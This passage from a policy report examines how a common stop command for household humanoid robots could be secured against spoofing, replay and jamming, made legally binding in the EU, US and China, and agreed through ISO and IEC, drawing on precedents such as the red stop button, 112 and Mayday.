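Public-key signatures are safer than a single secret key built into every robot, which someone could extract from one robot and use to forge messages to all of them. Each phone or button signs its messages with its own private key, and an approved body issues a certificate for the matching public key. A robot can check the signature and certificate without any previous contact with the sender. If someone steals a private key, the approved body can revoke that one certificate. The signature shows that an approved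 device sent the message but not that anyone is in danger, so a prankster with an ordinary phone could still stop the neighbours' robots.

Signatures also do not prevent someone from recording a genuine stop message and sending it again the next day. To block this, each robot could include a new random number in its announcements, and the sender would add that number to the message before signing it. A recording would then stop working within seconds. Waiting for the number could delay the stop by up to a second if the phone had not already been listening. A time stamp avoids this delay if the clocks in the phone and the robot are both roughly right.

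If robots obey only nearby senders, one sender can stop fewer of them. Signal strength is a poor measure of distance because an attacker can use a stronger transmitter. Ultra-wideband radio can measure the signal's travel time instead. Since no signal travels faster than light, a distant sender cannot appear close if the measurement is well protected. With a limit of 5 m, an attacker in the street could no longer stop every robot in a building, though a neighbour on the other side of the wall could still stop one.

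Rate limits need care, because a robot that ignores repeated stops may ignore a real one. After, say, three unexplained radio stops in ten minutes, a resident standing at the robot could be allowed to block the sender for an hour. The block should apply only to that sender's radio messages, so that shouts and the button on the robot still work. A log of each stop's sender, time and distance would help residents trace abuse. Changi General Hospital keeps its robots' messages for at least two weeks, which seems long enough for a home. To keep the log from becoming a record of who visited, phones could change their keys regularly, and only the approved body would be able to link those keys to one device.

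None of these measures prevents jamming, in which an attacker fills the radio band with noise. IEC's draft grades systems by how well they resist jamming and replayed recordings, but no radio resists a strong enough jammer. Jamming would stop every robot that must keep receiving a regular "heartbeat" signal to stay in motion. If the system instead uses a button that transmits only when pressed, jamming would block the stop command and the robots would keep moving. A robot that detects heavy noise and no valid messages should therefore warn people and slow down. People can still stop it by voice or with the button on its body.

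## Making a common stop command legally binding

A maker can ignore a published standard unless a law, a court or a large buyer gives the maker a reason to follow it. The European Union makes general safety requirements compulsory and uses standards to specify the details. The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards, backed by recalls and lawsuits. China can make a technical standard itself compulsory, and in December 2026 it began planning to do so for humanoid robots.

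### European Union: a stop device for machinery

EU law already requires at least one emergency stop device on most machines. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces it. Both exempt hand-held and hand-guided machines, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. The controls must be clearly identifiable and visible, and quickly accessible. They must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks.

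This wording makes it hard to defend a stop control that exists only in an app or under a cover. A spoken command is not a visible control, so a robot classed as machinery would still need a physical device even if ISO amended its emergency stop standard to accept speech.

The law is more flexible about what happens after the stop. The emergency stop clause does not require makers to cut the power. A separate clause on normal stops does, but the next clause allows the power to stay on where the machine's operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A standard could therefore let a humanoid stand still under power without a change in the law, although a national authority might read these clauses more strictly.

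### Is a humanoid that does chores a household appliance?

The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. This exclusion may matter more to a common stop command than anything in the emergency stop clause.

The outgoing Machinery Directive has a narrower exclusion, limited to products covered by the low voltage law. That law starts at 50 volts for alternating current and 75 volts for direct current. A robot with a 48-volt battery and a separate charger is below the threshold, so today it is arguably machinery and needs an emergency stop. The radio law has no lower voltage limit and covers almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. From 20 January, the same robot could fall outside machinery law because it contains a Wi-Fi chip, if it counts as a household appliance.

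The European Commission's guide to the old Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A maker could fairly argue that this description covers a humanoid that loads the dishwasher and wipes the table. The argument is weaker if the robot also lifts a frail man out of bed.

The draft revision of ISO 13482 supports treating such robots as machinery, because it has an annex that relates its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. That annex would serve little purpose for home robots if the Regulation excluded them all. But an annex to a standard cannot decide the scope of a law, and the draft also covers professional robots, which the exclusion does not affect. A general-purpose humanoid is probably machinery, but there is a reasonable case for excluding a robot sold only to clean and cook. The Commission could issue guidance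 to reduce the doubt, but only a court can settle the question.

If a humanoid counts as an appliance, the radio law applies the safety aims of the Low Voltage Directive to it, whatever its voltage. Those aims cover mechanical and electrical dangers but do not require an emergency stop. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, covers remaining risks to consumers by requiring products to be safe. An authority could use it to act against a 60 kg robot that nobody in the room can stop, but it would have to argue that the particular product is unsafe.

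### What a harmonised standard can and cannot do

To create a harmonised standard, the Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal request. They draft or adopt a text, with an annex that matches its clauses to the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Only a citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a market surveillance authority must presume that a robot built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The authority can still act if the robot proves dangerous.

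The ISO 13482 revision is partway through this process. The Slovenian catalogue entry for ISO's draft links it to the Commission's request M/605 and to both the old and new machinery laws. The draft has separate annexes for the two laws. If the Commission cites the final text, a maker who follows its clauses on stopping will find it much easier to show compliance.

That suits a requirement such as "stop without creating additional risks", which makers can meet in many ways, but it suits a common signal less well. Because a maker may prove compliance by another route, it could choose a different stop word, show that its robot stops just as safely, and stay within the law, even though visitors would not know the word its owner uses.

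The EU's rule on phone chargers avoids this problem. In 2022 it amended the Radio Equipment Directive to require a USB-C port on phones and several other devices, naming the technical standard in the law itself. The rule took effect for most of these devices in December 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it. A similar amendment could require every household robot with a radio to comply with a named standard for the stop command. It would cover robot vacuums, and it would cover humanoids whether or not they counted as machinery.

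A spoken stop could also make approval harder. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A maker could argue that a stop-word detector is not self-evolving if it does not change after training. If that argument failed, a maker who added a spoken stop to improve safety would face a longer approval process than one who offered only a button.

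### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is a poor legal basis for a universal robot stop because it covers only those people. A woman visiting her brother, for example, has not been assigned to oversee his robot, so the article does not require that she be able to stop it.

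Article 14 may not apply to the robot either. Amendments agreed in May 2026 delay the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also exempt machinery from the Act's direct requirements and let the Commission add rules on AI through the Machinery Regulation. For a humanoid classed as machinery, the stop button would become compulsory only if the Commission included it in those added rules. A humanoid classed as a radio-equipped appliance could still fall under Article 14, but only if its AI served a safety function and the radio law required an outside assessment.

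Liability may influence makers sooner. New EU product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court must presume that the robot was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. A robot that lacked a required emergency stop would be an obvious case.

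### United States: voluntary standards first

No federal agency approves household robots before they go on sale, and no federal safety rule sets out how they must stop. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write mandatory rules, but Congress has told it to rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to comply. To issue its own rule, the commission must also find that the rule's benefits are reasonable in relation to its costs, and that it is the least burdensome rule that would adequately reduce the risk.

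The commission has nonetheless regulated how a household machine stops. Since 1982, the blade of a new walk-behind power mower has had to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the control. The rule limits the stopping time but lets the maker choose the mechanism, much like the first part of the model clause for household robots. But the commission issued the rule only after mowers had injured large numbers of people, and household humanoids have no such record yet.

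Congress used a quicker method for garage door openers. In 1990, after closing doors had killed children, it took the protections against trapping people from UL 325, a voluntary standard, and made them compulsory for new residential openers. An opener must reverse the door within two seconds of the door hitting an obstruction. When UL revises those protections, the changes become part of the federal rule unless the CPSC objects.

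UL 3300, the voluntary North American standard for service robots, could follow the same path. Its committee could add a common stop command, and Congress could then make that part mandatory without writing the technical details itself. Even without a law, a retailer could refuse to stock robots that lack UL 3300 certification, or an insurer could charge their makers higher premiums.

The CPSC also has a narrower power that would suit a stop button. If an effective voluntary standard already requires a readily observable feature and most makers comply, the CPSC can declare that products without it are a substantial hazard. It did this in 2011 for hand-held hair dryers without protection against shock in water. Inspectors could easily check for a marked button on a robot, but they could not see whether the robot recognises a shouted "stop", so this power would probably not extend to the spoken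 command. The CPSC could also use it only once most robots already had the button.

Recalls can happen much sooner, but each covers only one product. A company must tell the commission promptly if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission then negotiates most recalls with the company, though it can order one after a hearing. A maker could fix a poor speech detector with a software update but would have to take the robots back to add a missing button.

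**Lawsuits** under state law may have the widest effect. In many states, an injured person can win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If most humanoids had a stop button on the front and back, a company that sold one without would struggle to justify its choice to a jury. Complying with a standard helps a defendant but does not usually end the case. Because makers can't be sure that compliance will protect them, they have a reason to add safety features. But each maker may add a different kind of stop, so a visitor may not know how to stop an unfamiliar robot.

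Robot bills in Congress have dealt mainly with Chinese-made machines in government use, and a Massachusetts bill would ban arming robots. Those measures would not change how a household robot stops. A state could require a stop command on its own, since federal law blocks state product standards only where a federal standard already covers the same risk. California would be the obvious candidate because it is so large that makers might build every robot they sell in the United States to its rule.

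### China: plans for nine mandatory standards

Chinese law distinguishes between recommended standards, which companies may choose to follow, and mandatory ones. Nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails a mandatory standard. Unlike in the EU, the manufacturer cannot prove the product safe in another way. A mandatory standard is therefore the most direct way to impose a single stop signal.

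China's mandatory safety standards for household appliances already cover robot vacuums, but it has none specifically for humanoids. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), an industry news report from RFID世界网, describes them as recommended. They cover a general framework, perception, decision-making, motion control, handling tasks and a simulated test platform.

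Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they include a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s when a robot is close to people. The article calls this limit a "red line", but it is only a recommendation within a recommended standard. Following it would still make any stop command more effective. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.05 m to stop after a shout, while one moving at 0.5 m/s, with the same delay and braking, stops within 0.46 m.

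The planned mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), inviting objections between 3 and 9 December to nine projects. The public is commenting on whether to write these standards and what they should cover, and there are no draft clauses yet.

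According to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, one of the nine standards deals with ethics, and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. Two cover mechanical and electrical safety, and two cover electromagnetic compatibility and chargers. The other four cover cryptography, data recording, sensitive personal information and the management of the whole machine.

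The ministry's notice puts the details of the nine projects in an annex. Neither the notice itself nor the press reports on the plans mention an emergency stop. The annex's entry on mechanical safety is the first place to check for one, because a stop button and limits on stopping time and distance would fit best in that standard. The electrical standard could cover when the power goes off, and the data recording standard could require a log of each stop.

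*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes the most publicised control in the plans, a one-touch way to turn off a humanoid's emotional mode. The standard would also require the robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, limit excessive emotional companionship, and have the user actively confirm any intimate physical contact. Turning off the emotional mode would presumably make the robot less affectionate, but would not necessarily make it stop walking or put down what it is holding.

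The switch is still a useful precedent because it shows that the ministry is willing to require one kind of control on every brand of humanoid. If it can require a one-touch control that ends a robot's displays of affection, it can also require one that stops the robot's movements. The two controls would have to look different, though, because a frightened visitor might otherwise press the affection switch, which would leave the robot moving.

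On 30 November, two days before the ministry's notice, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operations when necessary. This is similar in purpose to a stop command, but the guidelines are for research and development, and Xinhua's account mentions no signal, time limit or list of people who may intervene.

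If the nine projects survive the comment period, the Standardization Administration of China still has to approve them before formal drafting begins. Its earlier notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), shows what follows approval. It issued plans for 29 mandatory standards and told the responsible departments to organise drafting, public comment and technical review. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary, gives an 18-month cycle for each humanoid standard. If that is right and approval comes early in 2027, the texts could be ready in the second half of 2028, with some further time for makers to adapt.

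### Which system could act fastest

The dates in the table are rough estimates. They assume that each government decides in early 2027 that it wants a common stop command. None of these governments has made that decision so far.

| Jurisdiction | Stop rules in early December 2026 | Fastest plausible route to one compulsory signal | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Emergency stop device on most machinery; some home robots may leave this rule on 20 January 2027 | An amendment naming one standard, as for USB-C | About 2030 |
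| United States | No federal rule for household robots | A clause in UL 3300 that Congress makes compulsory | No realistic date before a serious accident |
| China | No mandatory standard for humanoids | A clause in the planned mechanical safety standard | About 2029 |

China could probably act first because it has not yet drafted its mandatory standards, and adding a clause now is easier than reopening a finished text. But the nine projects cover only humanoids. They might not cover a wheeled robot with two arms, depending on how the final texts define a humanoid, and they certainly would not cover a robot vacuum. The EU would take longer, but an amendment to its radio law could cover all three kinds of robot.

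If a robot is already hurting people, American and European authorities can seek a recall of that model within weeks or months. They can do this before a common standard exists, as long as they have evidence that the model is unsafe.

### One robot under three sets of rules

Different national rules are a familiar problem for robot exporters. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) tells the country's robot makers in its *出口商品技术指南* (2026) that technical regulations, standards and conformity checks have become a main obstacle to selling abroad. It reports that China exported $1.74 billion worth of robots in 2025, up 52%, most of them industrial.

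Some differences between markets' requirements only add features. Suppose China required a red button, the EU a spoken stop in each official language, and an American retailer a radio receiver. A maker could put all three on every robot and sell the same model everywhere. It would pay for some parts that a given market did not require, but it would have to test only one design. If it built a separate speech detector for each market, it might have to run the tests with 3,000 recorded commands and 3,000 hours of household sound for each detector.

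Contradictory rules cause more serious problems. If China's mechanical safety standard required the power to go off within two seconds of an emergency stop, a humanoid that could not sit down in that time would fall. The same fall could break Europe's rule against creating additional risks, and could lose the maker a lawsuit in the United States. The maker could redesign the robot to kneel faster, leave one market, or load different stopping software in each country. Different software would be cheapest, but a Chinese visitor to Berlin whose robot at home drops to its knees might expect a robot there to do the same, and reach for a child beside it while it is still standing.

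Rules on other subjects could interfere with the stop command too. The planned Chinese ethics standard would require automatic protection in private settings. If this meant switching off the microphones in a bedroom, the spoken stop would not work where a carer might be lifting someone out of bed. If the planned cryptography standard required robots to accept only signatures made with SM2, a Chinese algorithm, a visitor's foreign phone might be unable to stop them by radio. The standards could avoid these problems by exempting detectors that listen only for the stop word and receivers that accept only stop messages.

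A maker that cannot wait for governments to agree should design for the strictest compatible set of rules. For a humanoid, that means a visible button on the body and a stop that keeps the robot balanced, then lowers it to a stable position before cutting the power. The maker should also keep the stop words and radio format in software that it can update separately from the robot's balance and braking, so that it does not have to retest the whole stop when a country changes its rules on signals.

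## Getting countries and manufacturers to agree

Many people in robotics have called for better ways to stop humanoids. Most focus on what the robot does after someone presses a button, and few have discussed a stop signal that all manufacturers would share.

### Who has proposed what

Prather and Keller's IEEE study group on humanoids has come closest to calling for a standard stop command. The group wants people near a robot to have an accessible way of halting it. It notes that a button on the robot's body is always close to the robot, but people must be able to press it safely, and it must be usable by people with disabilities. It concludes that remote stops may need new and more accessible designs. The group does not propose a word, gesture, button position or radio message for stopping a robot. It gives more thought to signals from robots to people, and suggests that standards may have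 to define what a robot's lights mean.

The group also offers an example of a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0** cuts the power to every component at once.
- **Level 1** applies brakes to take the energy out of the robot's movement.
- **Level 2** makes the robot curl up, so that it takes up less space and covers its dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it.
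- **Level 3** has the robot check its surroundings and then move to a safe state. A sub-level keeps enough power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails.
- **Level 4** requires the robot to move at all times in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby.

The scale would give drafters a shared vocabulary, but it grades each robot by its best possible behaviour. A visitor needs to know the worst behaviour she might see, so a standard for a common stop command would have to grade robots by that. Level 2 is also risky in a home, because a robot that curls up without checking its surroundings could close its arms on a child.

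The group worked for 18 months. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather presents the result as a roadmap for later standards, not a standard itself.

Robot makers have asked for something more basic than a common command. In 2025, Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics complained that humanoids lacked even a red stop button. She was asking for a working stop function, which could still differ between brands. Her colleague Velagapudi described a gentler stop for Agility's humanoid, Digit, to MIT Technology Review. The robot has a set time to reach a safe state, and may drop whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours before it switches off. That is reasonable for a robot carrying plastic boxes in a warehouse, but a robot carrying boiling water past a child must not drop its load.

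### Fixing the goal or fixing the method

Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, chairs the ISO working group on robots that balance. He told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal, not the way of reaching it. Novanta, which also takes part, likewise says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them.

This approach makes sense because a rule requiring every robot to put both feet down wouldn't work for one on wheels and could shut out better future designs. Prather argues that warehouses, elder care and public spaces carry such different risks that a uniform approach to safety can't cover them all.

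ISO 13482 also shows the risk of writing a standard early. According to BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, the service robot market was young in 2014, and drafters had little experience of real use to draw on. The first edition therefore paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot, and some of its requirements did not match the parts that makers could buy.

A stop signal is different because people have to know it before they need it. A maker can improve a robot's balance with a software update, but it cannot teach a new stop signal to everyone who might visit its customers. In cars, engineers have replaced mechanical brakes with hydraulic ones and added anti-lock systems and regenerative braking, but drivers still press the middle pedal, or the left one in an automatic. If each carmaker had been free to choose its own brake control, a hired car would be dangerous to drive.

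A standard can therefore specify the signal and leave the stopping method open. This is compatible with what Vicentini wants, since he is discussing how a robot reaches safety, not how a stranger asks it to stop. It also addresses Prather's point, because the same shout can make a warehouse robot kneel and a care robot hold still.

The objection is stronger for some signals than for others. A red button and the word "stop" will probably still make sense in thirty years, but a particular radio technology may not. Drafters could set the button's appearance and the spoken words for the long term, and give the radio message a version number and a review date.

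A safety goal can also be too vague. Prather and Keller's study group complains that current robot standards often require only something like "fit for the safety goal", which gives the maker of a complex robot very little to design or test against. "Reach a safe state" is also too vague, because a robot such as Digit could meet it by dropping its load. A goal for household robots needs to cover the load, the people nearby and the time allowed.

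Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that robots should assess the context and respond in proportion, by slowing down, rerouting or pausing, instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This makes sense when the robot's own sensors detect a problem. But when a person calls for a stop, the robot should not decide whether the situation is serious enough to stop, because it may have missed the danger that made the person shout.

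### Who is in the room

The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reported that work on standards for industrial humanoids had revealed a disagreement among roboticists over how strict the rules should be. Some of this disagreement is probably commercial, because strict rules favour companies that already have safety engineers and certified parts, while lenient ones help newcomers sell sooner.

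Manufacturers have a large say in the ISO project. Tech Briefs named three leaders of the American delegation in 2025: Vicentini of Boston Dynamics; Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, who was also project leader; and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body. The committee needs their expertise, since few other people have built humanoid robots and seen how they fall. But they work mainly on industrial robots, and a rule that suits trained warehouse staff may not suit a visitor to someone's home.

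A company can also try to develop rules itself. According to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, Rob Gruendel, then chief safety engineer at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, announced a company centre that would develop safety standards for humanoids. Figure later dismissed him. The company told Gadget Review, in *The Steel-Door Warning*, that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations against it were false and would be discredited in court. Whatever the court decides, a single company's effort depends on its own staff and priorities, and rivals have little reason to adopt its stop command.

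Competing manufacturers from different countries can make a joint commitment without waiting for a treaty or a law. Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* records an open letter in which the company and five others, including Unitree of China and ANYbotics of Switzerland, opposed arming general-purpose robots. That promise was relatively easy to make because it required no new parts or product changes, but a common stop command would require both.

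Some of the people who would rely most on a stop command have little part in these discussions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the working groups revising ISO 13482 do not systematically represent the people home humanoids will affect most. He is especially concerned about older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots. He says a committee cannot avoid choosing whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk count as normal, but it can decide whether to make that choice openly.

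The robotics committee's public list of liaison organisations supports his point. ISO names four: euRobotics, IEEE, the International Federation of Robotics and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. None of them represents consumers, older people or disabled people. National delegations may include experts who do, and the committee exchanges documents with ISO's committees on ergonomics and assistive products. But Novanta describes working group meetings that last several days, with smaller groups meeting in between. A charity for stroke survivors usually can't pay an engineer to attend all of them, as a company can.

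Lee also argues that the revision has no binding limits or test methods for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. The 2024 draft does set reliability requirements for safety functions, but meeting them would not show whether a robot understands an 85-year-old who slurs the word "stop". A standards body could help by paying older and disabled people to take part.

### The route through ISO and the IEC

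A common stop command would have to pass through ISO, the IEC or both. Each country has one vote, so China and the United States have no more voting power than Denmark. A national body can propose a new standard, and so can an organisation with the closest form of liaison status. IEEE has that status in the robotics committee, so it could turn its study group's ideas into a formal proposal.

The table shows the usual ISO stages and the dates of the ISO 13482 revision. The revision did not have to start with a vote on a new proposal because the standard already existed.

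| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | ISO 13482 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee votes on whether to start | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, and at least five that supply experts in a committee this size | Work began in November 2021 |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | Agreement in the working group | 2021 to 2024 |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a full draft | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that is in doubt | 2021 to 2024 |
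| Enquiry | All ISO members may vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | August to November 2024 |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | The same as for the enquiry | Final draft registered in July 2025 |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard | No further vote | Still to come |

Abstentions do not count. If all 33 participating members of the robotics committee voted on a proposal, 22 would have to approve it. The enquiry vote is harder to pass. If only those 33 countries voted, nine votes against would defeat the draft even with 24 in favour, because nine is more than a quarter of the total. A group of countries that disliked the spoken command could therefore block the whole standard, which is a reason to keep the button and the spoken command in separate parts.

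If ISO's robotics committee accepted a proposal in 2027, a common stop standard might appear between 2030 and 2035. The 2030 date assumes a three-year schedule, like the one for ISO's standard for balancing robots. The ISO 13482 revision is still unpublished about five years after work on it began, and at that pace a stop standard might appear in 2032 or later. The ISO 13482 drafters also had an existing text to work from, while a common stop command would need a new one. The revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and a similar pace would mean publication in 2035.

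Responsibility for home robots is also divided between ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, and the IEC's appliance committee, TC 61. The division reflects the industries the machines came from, but it makes little sense to a visitor who sees several robots in a flat and wants to stop the one about to hurt someone.

The two organisations can set up a joint working group and vote on its text in parallel. The robotics committee, TC 299, already has a joint group with two IEC subcommittees for medical robots. A group on the stop command should also include the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on user interfaces, which exchanges documents with TC 299 and has published standards on voice commands and gestures. Joint work can still fail, as it did in 2015, when ISO abandoned the merger of the two standards on safe machine controls.

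If a joint group proved impossible, one committee could write a short standard defining the signal, and the other could refer to it. This would be less tidy, but both committees would use the same words and the same symbol for the button.

### China's standards programme

China may settle many of these questions before ISO does. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), and took comments until 23 September. The ministry wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards, which would cover testing, key technologies, complete systems, applications and safety. The plan is much wider than the nine mandatory standards the ministry proposed in December.

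Xinhua's account of the plan mentions unique identifiers and coding rules for humanoids, but no stop signal. A radio stop command needs a way to address one robot among several, so these rules could provide part of its message format.

The ministry already has a committee of more than 120 researchers, executives and policymakers for this work. Its secretary-general, Liang Liang, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that unified specifications would reduce coordination costs and avoid "low-level redundant work". The same argument applies to a stop command.

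China's choices will matter abroad because so many robot models are Chinese. The ministry said in July that the country had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total. If those models all responded to the same stop signal, makers elsewhere would have a good reason to adopt it too.

A government can also influence an international standard by bringing finished criteria to ISO. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (July 2013) reported that ISO would base its safety standards for care robots on the Japanese government's criteria. ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482 about six months later. China could likewise bring ISO finished criteria for a stop command, and other countries might accept them if the list of stop words included their languages.

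Trade law gives governments a further reason to work together on a standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, members should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. They must also notify other members of draft rules that differ from those standards and could affect trade. An ISO standard on the stop command would make it harder for a country to justify a different signal.

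### How three other signals became common

EN 418, a 1992 European standard for emergency stop equipment, specified a red button on a yellow background. ISO first published its own emergency stop standard in 1996. The timing helped adoption because a European directive required an emergency stop on most new machines from 1993. Makers had to fit a button anyway and lost almost nothing by making it red. Companies outside Europe that wanted to sell there had to follow the same law. The standard also specified only what people see and do, and left much of the engineering behind the button to the maker.

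The emergency number 112 took 36 years to reach every EU country. Europe's postal and telephone administrations recommended it in 1972, but it spread slowly until 1991, when the European Community required its members to introduce it. Bulgaria, the last EU country to do so, finished in 2008. The change was easier because countries could keep their old numbers alongside 112, and because the makers of GSM mobile phones built 112 into their handsets.

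Phone networks connected the emergency number 112 faster than people learned it. In European Commission surveys around 2010, only about a quarter of respondents could name it as the number to call anywhere in the EU. People would also have to learn an invented stop word, with the same difficulty.

The distress call "Mayday" became an international signal within a few years of being proposed. Frederick Mockford, a radio officer at Croydon airport near London, suggested it in the early 1920s, and an international conference in Washington adopted it in 1927. Much of the airport's traffic was with Paris, and the word sounds like the French *m'aider* ("help me"). It replaced "SOS" in speech because S was hard to make out over the radio.

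Mayday could be an unusual word because its users were trained radio operators, who had to learn the procedures anyway. They say it three times so that nobody mistakes talk about a distress call for a real one. The people around household robots have no such training, which is another reason to prefer a word people already shout, even though it causes more false triggers.

Publishing a standard does not ensure that manufacturers will adopt it. In 2002 ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, published a common vocabulary of spoken commands for phones and other devices, and later extended it to many more languages. No law required manufacturers to use it, and today's voice assistants still have different wake words. The red stop button and the emergency number 112 became widespread after laws required them, and a common stop command will probably need a law too.

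### A path in five stages

1. **Manufacturers could start in 2027 without a standard.** Several large makers could publicly agree that their robots will stop when someone says "stop" or presses a marked button. Prather and Keller's group already advises makers to build in features that future standards are likely to require. Meanwhile, a university or a national standards body could record what people shout in a staged mishap. Lack of money could block the research, and makers might refuse to join because of the look of the button or the nuisance of false triggers. Even a partial agreement has a drawback, since a visitor who trusts the signal will lose a second or two on a robot that ignores it.

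2. **A national body or IEEE could then make a formal proposal.** ISO's robotics committee plans to meet in Stockholm from 19 to 23 April 2027, which would be a good time to look for the five countries that must supply experts. The likeliest obstacle is a dispute with the IEC's appliance committee over who leads. Some members may also want to finish the ISO 13482 revision first.

3. **The joint group could publish a technical specification before a full standard.** This type of document needs a two-thirds vote but no public enquiry, so it can appear sooner and change more easily. ISO/TS 15066, on robots that work beside people, began this way in 2016, and ISO built its contents into the revised ISO 10218 in 2025. Test results could hold up this stage. If no detector recognised young children reliably enough, the group should publish the rules for the button and the stopped state, and leave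 speech optional until a detector passed.

4. **The committees would then add matching clauses to the product standards, and governments could make them compulsory.** ISO 13482, IEC 60335-2-2 and IEC 63682 would each need a reference to the common signal, with any exemption for robot vacuums stated in the text. Nine opposing votes could be enough to stop one of these changes. A country that had already made a different signal compulsory would also be reluctant to change it, which is why other governments should comment on China's mechanical safety standard while it is still only a plan.

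5. **People would have to learn which robots obey the signal.** A symbol on the robot could show this, and schools could teach it along with the emergency number. Older robots would be the main obstacle, because many could not recognise the command and would stay in homes for years. Makers could add it by software update to robots that already have a suitable microphone and processor. For the rest, a visitor would still need to find the button or ask the owner how to stop the robot.
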